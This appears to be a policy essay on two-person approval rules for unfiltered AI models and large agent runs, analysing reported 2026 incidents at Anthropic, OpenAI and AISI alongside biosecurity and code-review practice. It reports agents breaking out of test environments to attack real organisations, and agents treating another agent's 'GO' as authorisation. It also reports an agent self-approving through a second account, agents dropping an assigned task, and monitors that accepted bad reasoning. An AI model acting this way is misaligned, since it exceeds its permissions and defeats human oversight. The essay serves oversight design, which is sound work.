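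The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, opposed a national screening programme on the military model. The board's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) argued that pathogens differ from warheads in ways that matter for security. Scientists can isolate most of them from soil or infected animals, so even a perfectly secure laboratory would not be the only source. A tiny sample can also grow into a large quantity, which makes it hard to prove from an inventory that nothing is missing. The board feared that heavy security would push talented young researchers into other fields, and thought that isolating the remaining scientists from their peers might increase the insider threat.

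NSABB (2013) considered the two-person rule in guidance for laboratories. Some high-containment laboratories already required two people to be present during all work. The board thought this useful for tasks such as taking inventory, working with animals or training new staff. But the rule was expensive for small laboratories with few cleared people, and it could make the work more dangerous, because a scientist who feels she is keeping a colleague waiting may hurry. The board concluded that the government should not impose the rule and that each institution should decide after assessing its own risks.

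An observer in a high-containment laboratory also must wear protective equipment and accept some risk of infection. A non-specialist may not be able to tell an authorised experiment from an unauthorised one, and even a specialist could miss the theft of a tiny sample. A camera avoids the infection risk, and NSABB accepted that video could serve as the "second set of eyes". A recording can also clear an innocent employee after an incident. But the board also opposed compulsory cameras, partly because of the cost of installing them and storing the video.

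The board preferred to review each research project before it began and periodically afterwards. The reviewers would include people who understood the organism and the methods, and they would meet and take minutes instead of deciding by email. Federal regulators later required laboratories to assess people before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring those who had it. American policy therefore came to rely on approving people and projects, and let each institution decide whether people had to work in pairs at the bench.

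Some of the objections to pairing are weaker at an AI company. Reading a transcript carries no risk of infection, and hurrying at a keyboard can't cause a needlestick injury. A transcript is also a much better record because it contains the hazardous answer itself, while video from a virology laboratory mostly shows gloved hands moving clear liquid.

Other objections apply more strongly. Text is easier to copy than a culture, so a company can't take an inventory of dangerous answers. Open-weight models are the equivalent of the natural sources the board mentioned. Anyone can download one and retrain it not to refuse, so an employee who can't get a session may use one instead. An approval rule therefore protects only against the help that the company's own model would give beyond what an open-weight model can.

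### Would an approver have prevented Anthropic's two failures?

Both failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 gave outside contractors access to models without biological filters. In the larger one, an internal-use flag switched off the classifiers for about 50,000 contractors over eleven months. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, according to The Next Web, and many of their employers could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

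A second person could have intervened when somebody first applied the flag to the contractors' traffic, but whether they did would have depended on what they were shown. Marking one more platform as "internal" would have looked routine, as the payment to Revlon's lenders did to three people at Citibank. An approver who saw "turns off biological filters and their log for 50,000 people" would probably have questioned the change.

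Requiring approval for each session would also have exposed the error, without relying on anyone's judgement. The contractors produced 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day. If the servers had blocked every unfiltered conversation that lacked a second person's approval, the platform would have stopped working on the first day and somebody would have investigated. A rule that existed only in the staff handbook, or on a screen that employees used, would have had no effect because the contractors used neither.

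An expiry date would have limited the damage even if everyone had missed the original mistake. If the exemption had lapsed every 30 days, someone would have had to justify it about eleven times.

Anthropic's search of the stored transcripts shows that a missing check is hard to make up for later. An AI model read every message that people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic teams using the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possibly harmful uses but no clear misuse.

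That review was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. A malicious contractor with a red-teaming job would have asked the same kinds of questions as his colleagues, so his transcripts would have been among those that staff only sampled. If one of the 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had only an 8% chance of including it. With ten malicious transcripts, the chance of picking at least one would have been 57%, and the reader would still have had to recognise it. A research plan would have helped by giving the reader something to compare each transcript with.

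In its February 2026 report, published while the filters were off, Anthropic did not count the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of that month's risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. A company that wants a two-person rule for unfiltered models therefore first has to find every way to access them.

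The second failure was smaller but deliberate. A few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key, and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview.

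Someone who steals a key won't ask for approval, so the server would have had to check for it, for example by rejecting any key that did not belong to a named person with a current approval. A second person might also have caught the problem earlier, when someone made Mythos Preview available through that route, by asking who else could use it.

The blogger thezvi thought it unlikely that the contractors had worked on biological weapons and worried more about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Distillation takes thousands of answers, most of them harmless. An approver who only looked for dangerous biology would miss it, but a limit on the number of prompts in each session would catch it.

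Both failures show that people can reach an unfiltered model without anyone deciding that they should. Neither began with a researcher asking a colleague for permission, so they provide little evidence about how often employees would misuse an approved session.

### Question, session, plan or person

Suppose six red-teamers have four weeks to measure how much a new model could help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen. The model has been trained not to refuse, its classifiers are off, and the team expects to send it 10,000 prompts. The second person's workload depends mostly on what he has to approve. The times below are assumptions that allow for a quick but genuine review.

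| What needs approval | Decisions | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 333 hours |
| Each person's daily session | 120 | 10 minutes | 20 hours |
| The research plan | 1 | 3 reviewers, 4 hours each | 12 hours |
| Each person | 6 | 1 hour | 6 hours |

Approving each question would probably give the least protection for the time it takes, even though it looks like the strictest option. The approvers would face 500 questions every working day and would almost certainly rubber-stamp them. They would also have little basis for telling misuse from legitimate work, because red-teamers write prompts that are supposed to look malicious.

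Reviewing questions one at a time can also hide a pattern. Anthropic is moving towards keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly because each step of a weapons project can look harmless alone, as ai.rud.is explained. The company had caught several attacks on customers' systems only by looking across many requests. If software sent each question to a randomly chosen approver, no approver would see enough of them to notice a pattern. Random assignment makes collusion harder, but it works better when approvers are assigned whole projects rather than single questions.

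Approving each session takes far less time than approving each prompt. If the approver only made a one-minute phone call to check that the account had not been stolen, 120 sessions would take two hours. But each session would contain about 83 prompts on average, and the approver would know only their stated purpose.

Approving each person takes the least work, and Anthropic already does something similar for customers who need models without classifiers. In May 2025 it said that it checked whether these customers' organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. None of those checks concerns a particular question. People also tend to stay approved after the reason for approving them has ended, so a red-teamer who moved to another project could keep her access unless someone remembered to remove it.

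A research plan gives the second person something specific to judge. For this project it would list the six people, the model, the missing protections, the dates, the organisms and kinds of question, the maximum number of prompts, and who may read the answers. Reviewers would have time to ask whether the team could learn the same thing from a less dangerous organism or with some of the classifiers left on, a question that someone approving thousands of prompts one by one would probably not raise.

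Software could then enforce most of the plan. It could block a seventh user, end access after the fourth week and stop the project at 10,000 prompts. Limits on topics are harder to enforce. A classifier could compare each prompt with the plan and hold any that seemed to fall outside it for a second person to review. If it held 2% of them and each review took five minutes, the 200 reviews would add 17 hours to the 12 spent on the plan. The total of 29 hours is less than a tenth of the time it would take to approve every question.

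That arrangement depends on how well a classifier can detect departures from the plan, and no developer has published a measurement of this. A dishonest researcher could also write a plan vague enough to cover almost anything, so reviewers would have to reject such plans.

### Who can judge, and who else learns the answers

NSABB wanted reviewers to have expert knowledge of the organisms and methods involved, and of the ways someone could misuse the results. It also suggested including a member of the laboratory's technical staff if possible. An AI company may employ very few people with that expert knowledge, and some of them will be the people making the requests.

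Much of the judgement doesn't need a virologist, though. A colleague from another safety team can check that the study exists, that the requester works on it and that an older model wouldn't be adequate, and can ask why it takes 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000. The specialist is needed to judge whether a line of inquiry goes further than the test requires. Because a plan can wait a few days, the company could bring in an outside specialist for this, which would be impractical for a session that someone wants to start in ten minutes.

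Approvers may themselves become a risk if they learn hazardous information from the requests. Vaccination can protect the second person in a pathogen laboratory from the organism, but nothing similar can keep an approver at an AI company from wanting to use what they learn. An approver who reads a plan in advance sees the questions but not the model's answers. This is much less dangerous than sharing the session or reviewing the transcripts, which exposes the approver to both, although a precise question from an expert can reveal which approach she thinks would work.

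The number of people exposed depends heavily on whether approvers review each session or the plan as a whole. If each of the project's 120 sessions went to a random member of a pool of 50 qualified approvers, about 46 of them would see at least one request. If a three-person panel reviewed the plan instead, only its members would be exposed. A company that feared collusion could still choose those three at random from the pool.

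### Filters that stay on

Leaving the classifiers on by default would remove the need for many approvals. A researcher who studies whether a model lies, or how well it writes code, may need a model that doesn't refuse, but she has no use for answers about pathogens. The biological classifier could stay on without interfering with her work.

This works only if the classifier rarely interrupts harmless work, because people who keep hitting a filter will ask for exemptions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that flags many fewer harmless biology requests than the version at the model's launch, while still generally catching harmful content and research with both good and bad uses. The case for making employees justify turning such classifiers off grows stronger as the classifiers improve.

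Some work can't be done this way and needs an approved plan. Testers who want to know what a thief could extract from the model have to see the answers the classifier would block, and so do the people who write training examples for the next classifier.

A filter that is supposed to be on can also fail silently, as the contractors' did. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, recommends keeping logging independent of the switch for blocking and regularly testing filters with known violations. If Anthropic had sent one forbidden test question through the contractor platform each day, it would probably have discovered the gap within a day instead of eleven months. Such a test takes almost no staff time and catches this kind of mistake more reliably than a second person would.

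### Logs that someone reads

Complete logs with sampled review are the AI company's version of the laboratory camera. The requester can start work at once, and a reviewer reads some of the exchanges later. If the reviewer reads a random fraction f of them, and b of them are malicious, the chance that he reads at least one malicious exchange is

1 − (1 − f)ᵇ

Anthropic's estimate that a non-expert would need dozens of queries makes sampling look fairly strong. A skilled person who needs only one answer is much harder to catch:

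| Share of exchanges read | One malicious exchange | 24 malicious exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |

Anthropic's monitor sampled 0.02% of the company's remaining internal traffic (first row). At that rate, it would pick about two of the red-teamers' 10,000 prompts, and ai.rud.is noted that even this coverage was inconsistent. The monitor examined a quarter of the consequential actions that AI agents took in common coding tools, because Anthropic built it mainly to find AI systems that misbehave, rather than a biologist who asks a question and reads the answer.

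Reading 10% of the project's exchanges would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, slightly longer than reviewing the plan and the prompts that fell outside it. An AI model could first read all the exchanges, as one did with the contractors' messages, and flag the most suspicious for review. But in a red-teaming project, many questions would be alarming, and the model would need the plan to identify those that weren't part of the project.

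People disagree about how much a single answer can help. thezvi argued that someone might be stuck on just one or a few obstacles, so a single exchange could help them substantially. If he is right, even a review of everything the next morning would be too late to stop the most capable insiders, who are also the people a developer employs to do this research. This is the best reason to involve a second person before the work starts.

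Complete logs are hazardous because they collect the model's most dangerous answers in one place. Anyone who could read them freely could get those answers without opening a session. Reading the transcripts of an unfiltered project should therefore require a second person's approval too, and the company should delete the answers once it no longer needs them for research or investigation.

### Making the dangerous version only for a test

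Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups, has suggested that developers make safeguard-free versions only for specific tests and delete them afterwards. If the red-teamers' model existed for four weeks of the year, neither a thief who took over one of their accounts nor a researcher who grew resentful after the project ended could use it during the other 48.

The suggestion also replaces a hard judgement with two easy ones, because creating a model that doesn't refuse and deleting it are rare, distinct events. One person could request the training run and another could check it against the approved plan. After the model is deleted, the second person could confirm from the storage system's records that no copies or backups remained.

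Deleting these versions would force developers to repeat work, since they also use them for purposes other than testing. At a busy company, some approved project might always be running, so the versions might never be deleted. Deletion also offers little protection against an employee who can reach the original weights and the training software. She could make another version, so the approval rule for weights would have to cover her.

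Deleting the dangerous version of a model can't help when the only protection it lacks is a classifier, because that version is the ordinary model with one setting changed. That is how 50,000 contractors came to use it. A company would need to require a second person's approval to change that setting and put an expiry date on the change.

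## Should a second person approve the launch of a large agent run?

A second person would probably have approved the agent run that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI, and old instructions led his agent to start other agents without permission checks.

At launch there was only one agent. An approver would have seen the employee's name, the cluster and a loosely worded task. The agents that would lack permission checks did not exist yet, and the cause was a line in instructions left over from earlier work. To catch the problem, the approver would have had to open those instructions, find the line and understand what it did. A colleague who used the same instructions every week would have been especially unlikely to question them.

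The lack of monitoring would have been easier to notice because it was already true before the run began. If the company's own systems had displayed "this run will leave no monitoring record" on the launch screen, even an approver in a hurry might have stopped. It would also have helped to choose the approver from the people who ran the cluster or had jobs on it, because they had something to lose and therefore a reason to ask what the agents could delete.

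Anthropic admits, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use on its very sensitive clusters.

### Would checking the configuration have helped?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real organisations. All three had removed some of the models' usual safeguards for the tests. The causes differed, and a second person would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

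Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a configuration error that gave models internet access during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing. In September, Anthropic reported that a later search had found a seventh run, from January.

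Asking a colleague to approve these launches would have achieved very little, because he would have seen the same prompt the model received, including the false statement about the internet. The crews at Minot similarly relied on paperwork that listed the wrong missiles.

Asking him to test the connection would have been far more useful. He could have tried to open an ordinary web page from inside the test machine. If it loaded, the machine was not sealed off from the internet. The test takes a minute and requires no judgement about what the model might do. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before each evaluation.

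Software has to do most of this checking, because a person spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 runs would have needed 11,750 hours. It makes more sense for a second person to check each test environment once and confirm that the software raises an alarm when someone deliberately leaves a connection open. Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute, since a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

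OpenAI's environment would have passed the web page test. Its agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they got out through previously unknown flaws in that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the package service had its own internet access. A sceptical colleague might have asked why a sealed test depended on a service connected to the internet, but could not have found the flaws by reading a launch request.

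A configuration check at AISI would have found the settings staff intended, because they had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A second person could have helped only by asking whether the old decision still made sense. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

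### What should trigger approval

Developers launch agents all day, so requiring a second person's approval for every launch would quickly lead to rubber-stamping. Banks sort payments by amount, but the size of an agent run is a weak guide to the harm it could do. The run that deleted the jobs began with one agent. Each of Anthropic's incidents in the hacking tests involved a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A rule that covered only runs with more than 100 agents or runs longer than a week would have missed all of them.

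The number of agents still matters when they can communicate. In OpenAI's tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They shared what they found, so each agent could start from the others' discoveries. The computing budget for each agent matters too. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort were behind most of the activity.

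Powerful permissions are a more direct warning, but they have become common. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Requiring approval for every run with that much access would cover a lot of ordinary engineering. A narrower rule would require approval only when a run could delete or alter other people's work in a way the company can't reverse.

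Missing safeguards should probably count most in deciding whether a launch needs a second approver. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Few cuts to a run's budget or schedule would reduce risk that much.

The disclosures also point to a trigger that a company might overlook, a task with no permitted solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. In some runs at AISI, faulty prompts led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, although agents also overstepped with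 proper instructions. An approver should ask whether anyone has confirmed that the task is possible, and what the agent should do if it gets stuck.

A workable rule could require a second person in any of these cases:

- The run lacks a usual safeguard and can reach anything outside its own test machine.
- The run can permanently delete or change other people's work, whatever its size.
- The run exceeds 100 agents, three days or $50,000 of computing, and has internet access or can change shared systems.

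The exact limits are guesses, and a company would have to adjust them. Three invented runs show how they would apply:

| | Fix a failing software test | Clear old files from shared storage | Measure an unreleased model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Duration | 8 hours | 6 hours | 14 days |
| Computing budget | $200 | $300 | $400,000 |
| Permissions | Edit a private copy of the code | Delete other people's files | Attack practice machines |
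| Internet access | None | None | Open, to download tools |
| Safeguards | All on | All on | Hacking classifiers off |
| Second person | No | Yes | Yes, with a full review |

The engineer who wants to fix the software test can launch her agent alone, since a colleague will review the change before it joins the shared code. The file-clearing run costs only $100 more, but it could destroy months of someone's work. Whoever is responsible for the storage should approve it. He might ask for a list of the files first, or have the system keep deleted files for 30 days. Making the files recoverable is better than relying on careful approval, because the run would then no longer need approval.

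For the hacking test, the approver should read the plan while somebody else tests the network. The approver should also ask whether the agents need the open internet. If staff can download the tools beforehand and put them on the test machines, they can close the connection.

As with payments, the size limits should apply to each person's total, so that nobody can avoid approval by splitting a run. Agents can also start other agents on their own. If one agent starts three others, and each new agent starts three more, there are 364 agents after five rounds. The approved number therefore has to include every agent the run starts, directly or indirectly.

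### Consent given once to a run that keeps changing

The main weakness of approving launches is that the approver relies on a description written before the run begins, and the run can depart from that description within hours. Better triggers for requiring approval don't solve this.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a mild version of this in an experiment on the company's own safety research. Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent grew uneasy about helping to get around safety monitoring, so it decided to refine known techniques instead of looking for new ones, and recorded this in a shared notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and a person noticed the change only when they opened the notebook three days later.

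thezvi had some sympathy for the agents, given what Anthropic had asked them to do, and blamed the process for the late discovery. Whoever is right about that, an approver who had agreed to a search for new techniques would have been wrong about what the run was doing for most of a week's work. In OpenAI's tests the drift went in a much more dangerous direction, as agents took up goals from one another and some stopped working on their own tasks.

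An expiry date limits how long an outdated approval can last. If the relevant facts change at a random moment, a run continues for half the approval period on average before its approval expires. That is 15 days for a monthly approval and 12 hours for a daily one. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems on July 11. A daily approval would have expired at least twice in between, whereas a weekly one might not have expired.

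Renewal helps only if the approver learns something new. The renewal screen should show what has changed since the last approval, such as the number of agents, their spending and the systems they have contacted. The original request or a chart of rising scores would add little. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends reading random raw outputs instead of examples the model has picked. In the notebook experiment, the approver would have needed to read only a few pages of the notebook.

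Hundreds of agents can do a lot in twelve hours, so some changes should suspend a run immediately. Software can compare the run with its approval and pause it if an agent gains a new permission or contacts a system the approval doesn't list, or if the number of agents exceeds the approved limit. The run would then stay paused until a second person agreed to the wider scope. A change of goal is harder to detect this way because the permissions may stay the same, so scheduled renewal is still necessary.

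After AISI made its decision about internet access, the network setting stayed the same, but the models became much more capable of exploiting it. This suggests that an approval should also name the model, and lapse when staff replace it with a stronger one.

New agents need a stricter rule than renewal. An agent should never be able to give the agents it starts more permissions or less monitoring than it has. If software had enforced this on Anthropic's cluster, and the first agent's own checks had been on, the old instructions could not have switched off the checks for the others.

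### Two people to start, one to stop

Launching a run should take two people, but either should be able to stop it alone. Suppose each has a 70% chance of recognising that a run has become dangerous, independently of the other. If either can stop it, the chance that someone does is 91% (1 − 0.3²). If both have to agree, the chance of a stop falls to 49% (0.7²). A needless stop wastes some computing and annoys the team, but pausing the agents without deleting their work limits both.

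The power to stop a run does little good if people are reluctant to use it. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking test. OpenAI reported that the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the package service.

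OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also building tools to halt whole categories of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds. AISI's staff responded quickly, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days.

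Restarting a stopped run should again require approval from two people. OpenAI rebuilt the package service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the next day the agents began to rebuild their message board. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the leaders handling the July response did not understand that this was going on. A second approver from that team would have helped, but one who knew only that the service was working again would have had every reason to agree. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

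### Can an AI system be the second party?

People can't approve every action in a large run. If each of the 500 agents in the invented hacking test takes one action a minute for 14 days, they take about 10 million actions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 28,000 hours. An AI reviewer can examine every action before it takes effect and, unlike a person, doesn't get bored after days of reviewing.

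Results from automated monitoring are encouraging so far. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents and found that those blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that review autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. OpenAI has a similar feature, auto-review, in which another model examines risky actions before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

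These figures probably overstate the reviewers' performance, because both companies tested them on incidents they already understood. An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent it is reviewing. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. One of Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors accepted this reasoning, so it would have missed the incident. A human approver can also believe a bad explanation, but is less likely to share an AI model's particular errors.

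Agents may also treat each other's consent as authorisation. During OpenAI's incident, one agent hesitated because it recognised that it had no permission to act against an outside company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A company that let one agent approve another's request without further limits would be making this kind of approval part of its procedures.

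An agent in a 2026 AISI test approved its own change through a second account, so a company must tie every approval to a distinct human. A login alone doesn't show that a distinct human gave the approval, but a physical security key could if agents can't operate it.

Human reviewers have failed too. Anthropic found that some of its staff had wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use for too long. It is therefore unwise to let a person casually overrule an AI reviewer, even though only the person's consent counts as approval.

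It is sensible to let AI reviewers refuse actions but not authorise them. They can block an action within the approved scope or suspend the run, but only a second human can widen the scope or switch off a safeguard. Adding a reviewer that can only refuse lets no extra actions through, unless people become less careful because it is there. It does create false alarms, which staff have to examine. If it wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of the 10 million actions, they would have about 10,000 cases to examine, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. At one in 10,000, the work would fall to about 84 hours, which a team could manage over two weeks.

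### Automatic controls and the exceptions to them

For accidents, automatic controls are better than an approver. Anthropic is building controls against accidentally weakened agents that would hold staff to a new standard. For its hacking tests, that standard includes a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. According to ai.rud.is, blocks now in place would very likely have stopped the agents that deleted the jobs from skipping their permission checks.

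Such controls work the same way on every launch, and they don't depend on anyone reading old instructions. They also apply to agents that other agents start, which an approver can't see at launch. A company should build these controls rather than ask colleagues to approve every launch if it has to choose between the two.

But Anthropic described the new controls as protection against accidents. An employee may have a good reason to run agents with fewer protections, as the hacking tests show, so there has to be a way to turn a control off. ai.rud.is noted that the company's existing monitoring was simple to disable. If one person can turn off a control alone, it offers little protection against a malicious insider or an honest engineer who is tired of being blocked.

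The second person's consent is most useful when someone asks to turn off permission checks. A control would have blocked the employee's agent when it tried to start other agents without those checks. The employee could then have corrected the instructions and carried on without asking anyone. If he needed the checks off, he would have had to request that, and his colleague would have been deciding about the dangerous setting instead of an open-ended task on a cluster.

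## What do two-person rules cost in speed and morale?

A two-person rule takes the approver's time, keeps the requester waiting and interrupts both of them. It can also discourage people from proposing a project. The approver's time is easy to count, but nobody records the projects people decided weren't worth the trouble.

### Hours, interruptions and abandoned ideas

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each make five requests a week that need approval, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviews would take about 167 hours a week, slightly more than four people working 40-hour weeks could do. If the company required approval for only 2% of those requests, reviewing those 20 would take a little over three hours a week.

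If an approver costs $400,000 a year, reviewing every request costs about $1.7 million and reviewing 2% of them costs about $33,000. A frontier developer could afford either, but it would have more trouble finding four people who can judge the requests and are willing to review them full time.

The company could instead spread the work, so that each of the 200 researchers spends 50 minutes a week reviewing and gets one interruption a day. Someone who stops in the middle of a hard problem also needs time to get back into it. If the requester and the approver each lose ten minutes of concentration per request, which is only a guess, 1,000 requests use another 333 hours, twice as long as the reviews themselves.

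Waiting for approval doesn't delay a requester who asks on Monday for a session she has planned for Thursday. It disrupts her work more when an unexpected answer gives her an idea outside her approved scope, because she has to stop while the idea is fresh. Waiting can also leave equipment idle, which wastes $48,000 a day if her job has reserved 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

A researcher with a hunch that would take 20 minutes to test may not bother if getting permission takes a day. The rule can then look efficient, because the queue gets shorter when people give up. The tests lost this way are mainly safety work, because the people who need models without safeguards are mostly those measuring the dangers, while a colleague who uses an ordinary coding agent to make the next model more capable needs no approval.

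Some abandoned projects are no loss, since the rule is partly meant to make people reconsider. A company could use an anonymous survey to ask staff what they decided not to propose, and why. If most of what they list is useful safety tests, the rule covers too much.

### Why a busy approver causes long waits

Waits grow much faster than workload. In the simplest model of a queue, requests reach a single approver at random moments and review times vary widely around an average of s. If the approver is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

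s × u/(1 − u)

For reviews that take ten minutes on average, this gives:

| Share of time the approver is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

Requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch up, and an approver who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear them. If every review took exactly ten minutes, waits would be half as long but would grow in the same way.

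Four full-time approvers could not keep up with the 200 researchers, because they would have 160 hours a week for 167 hours of work. Five would be busy 83% of the time. If the software assigned each request to one of the five at random, the average wait would be 50 minutes. If all five took requests from a shared queue, the average would drop to about seven minutes, because no request would wait for one approver while another was free.

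A shared queue protects less against collusion than random assignment does, since a requester could wait until only her friend was free. The company could make this harder by hiding who is free and having the software choose at random among the available approvers.

These figures assume that approvers are always free to review requests. Most would have other work, and they would go home at night. A request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday to an approver who starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday would wait 63 hours for a ten-minute review.

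### How long programmers wait for a second person

Code review gives a more realistic idea of the delay, because the reviewers have their own code to write. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) collected the norms at several large companies. Google expects a reviewer to respond within 24 working hours, and a study at Meta found that reviews start to feel slow after about 24 hours. Palantir, a data analysis company, wants reviews done in hours rather than days, and asks reviewers who can't do that to tell the author immediately so she can find someone else. Earlier research on actual practice at AMD, Google and Microsoft also converged on about 24 hours.

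Volunteer projects are slower. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a median of three to four days for open-source reviews, although code authors usually got their first feedback promptly. Reviews also finished sooner when both the author and the reviewer were experienced, which is another reason not to assign approvals to whoever is most available.

Programmers mind the delay even though they can usually start on something else. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites a Microsoft study in which response time was the main concern about code review. An AI developer that added approvals to people's existing jobs should therefore expect waits closer to a day than to ten minutes. Waiting a day is reasonable for a research plan that took two weeks to write, but it would be intolerable for each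 session with a model.

### Do outside approvals make changes safer?

Many companies send software changes for approval to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote them. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google, surveyed technology organisations to find out whether this works, and its founders published the results in the 2018 book *Accelerate*. External approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The founders called it "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted by Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

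DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, partly because this satisfies regulators who require separation of duties. DORA objects to reviewers who are too far from the work to understand it, not to having a second person involved. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

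Correlations like these can't show that outside approval is useless. A company whose changes often fail may add a board for that reason, and the board could then prevent many failures without making the company look better than its competitors. The failures in these surveys are also ordinary breakdowns, so stopping one act of sabotage in ten years would hardly change the failure rate. The evidence on speed is more convincing, because it's easy to see how waiting for a board's approval would delay a release.

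Other evidence suggests that what a company sends for approval matters more than whether it has a board. *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that effective change management correlated strongly with keeping systems available, but referring every change to a board did not. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied about a million changes at financial firms. Their boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Engineers may have fixed or withdrawn their weakest proposals beforehand, so these figures don't prove that the boards were careless. But a board that rejects nothing all year is worth having only if it improves what people submit.

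DORA also found evidence that slow approvals can increase risk by leading teams to save up changes and release them together, so more can go wrong at once. A researcher who waits a day for each session would likewise learn to ask for a month of wide access instead of an afternoon of narrow access. Reviewers would get fewer requests, but each would be harder to judge and would permit more.

DORA's complaint about people too far from the work also applies to approvers from outside the requester's team. Someone who does similar work on another project is a reasonable compromise, but a committee of executives would be too far removed.

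### When AI makes the queue longer

AI lets each person produce more work that needs checking, and waiting times grow faster than the number of requests. If approvers are busy 60% of the time, a ten-minute review waits 15 minutes on average. If agents help the same staff make 50% more requests, the approvers are busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to 90 minutes. If requests double instead, the backlog grows until the company hires more approvers or people stop asking.

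There is little public data on review times since AI began writing so much code. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 84% of research software engineers spent up to five hours a week on reviews, and the vast majority got a response within a week. Compared with an earlier survey, they may have waited slightly longer for a first response but got a final decision sooner. This evidence is not enough to attribute either change to AI. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites a literature review which concluded that AI tools can reduce the work and time a review takes.

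Anthropic has said that by spring 2026 it was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on every environment that the automated checks flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could remove or fix them. Partly for this reason, in April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze.

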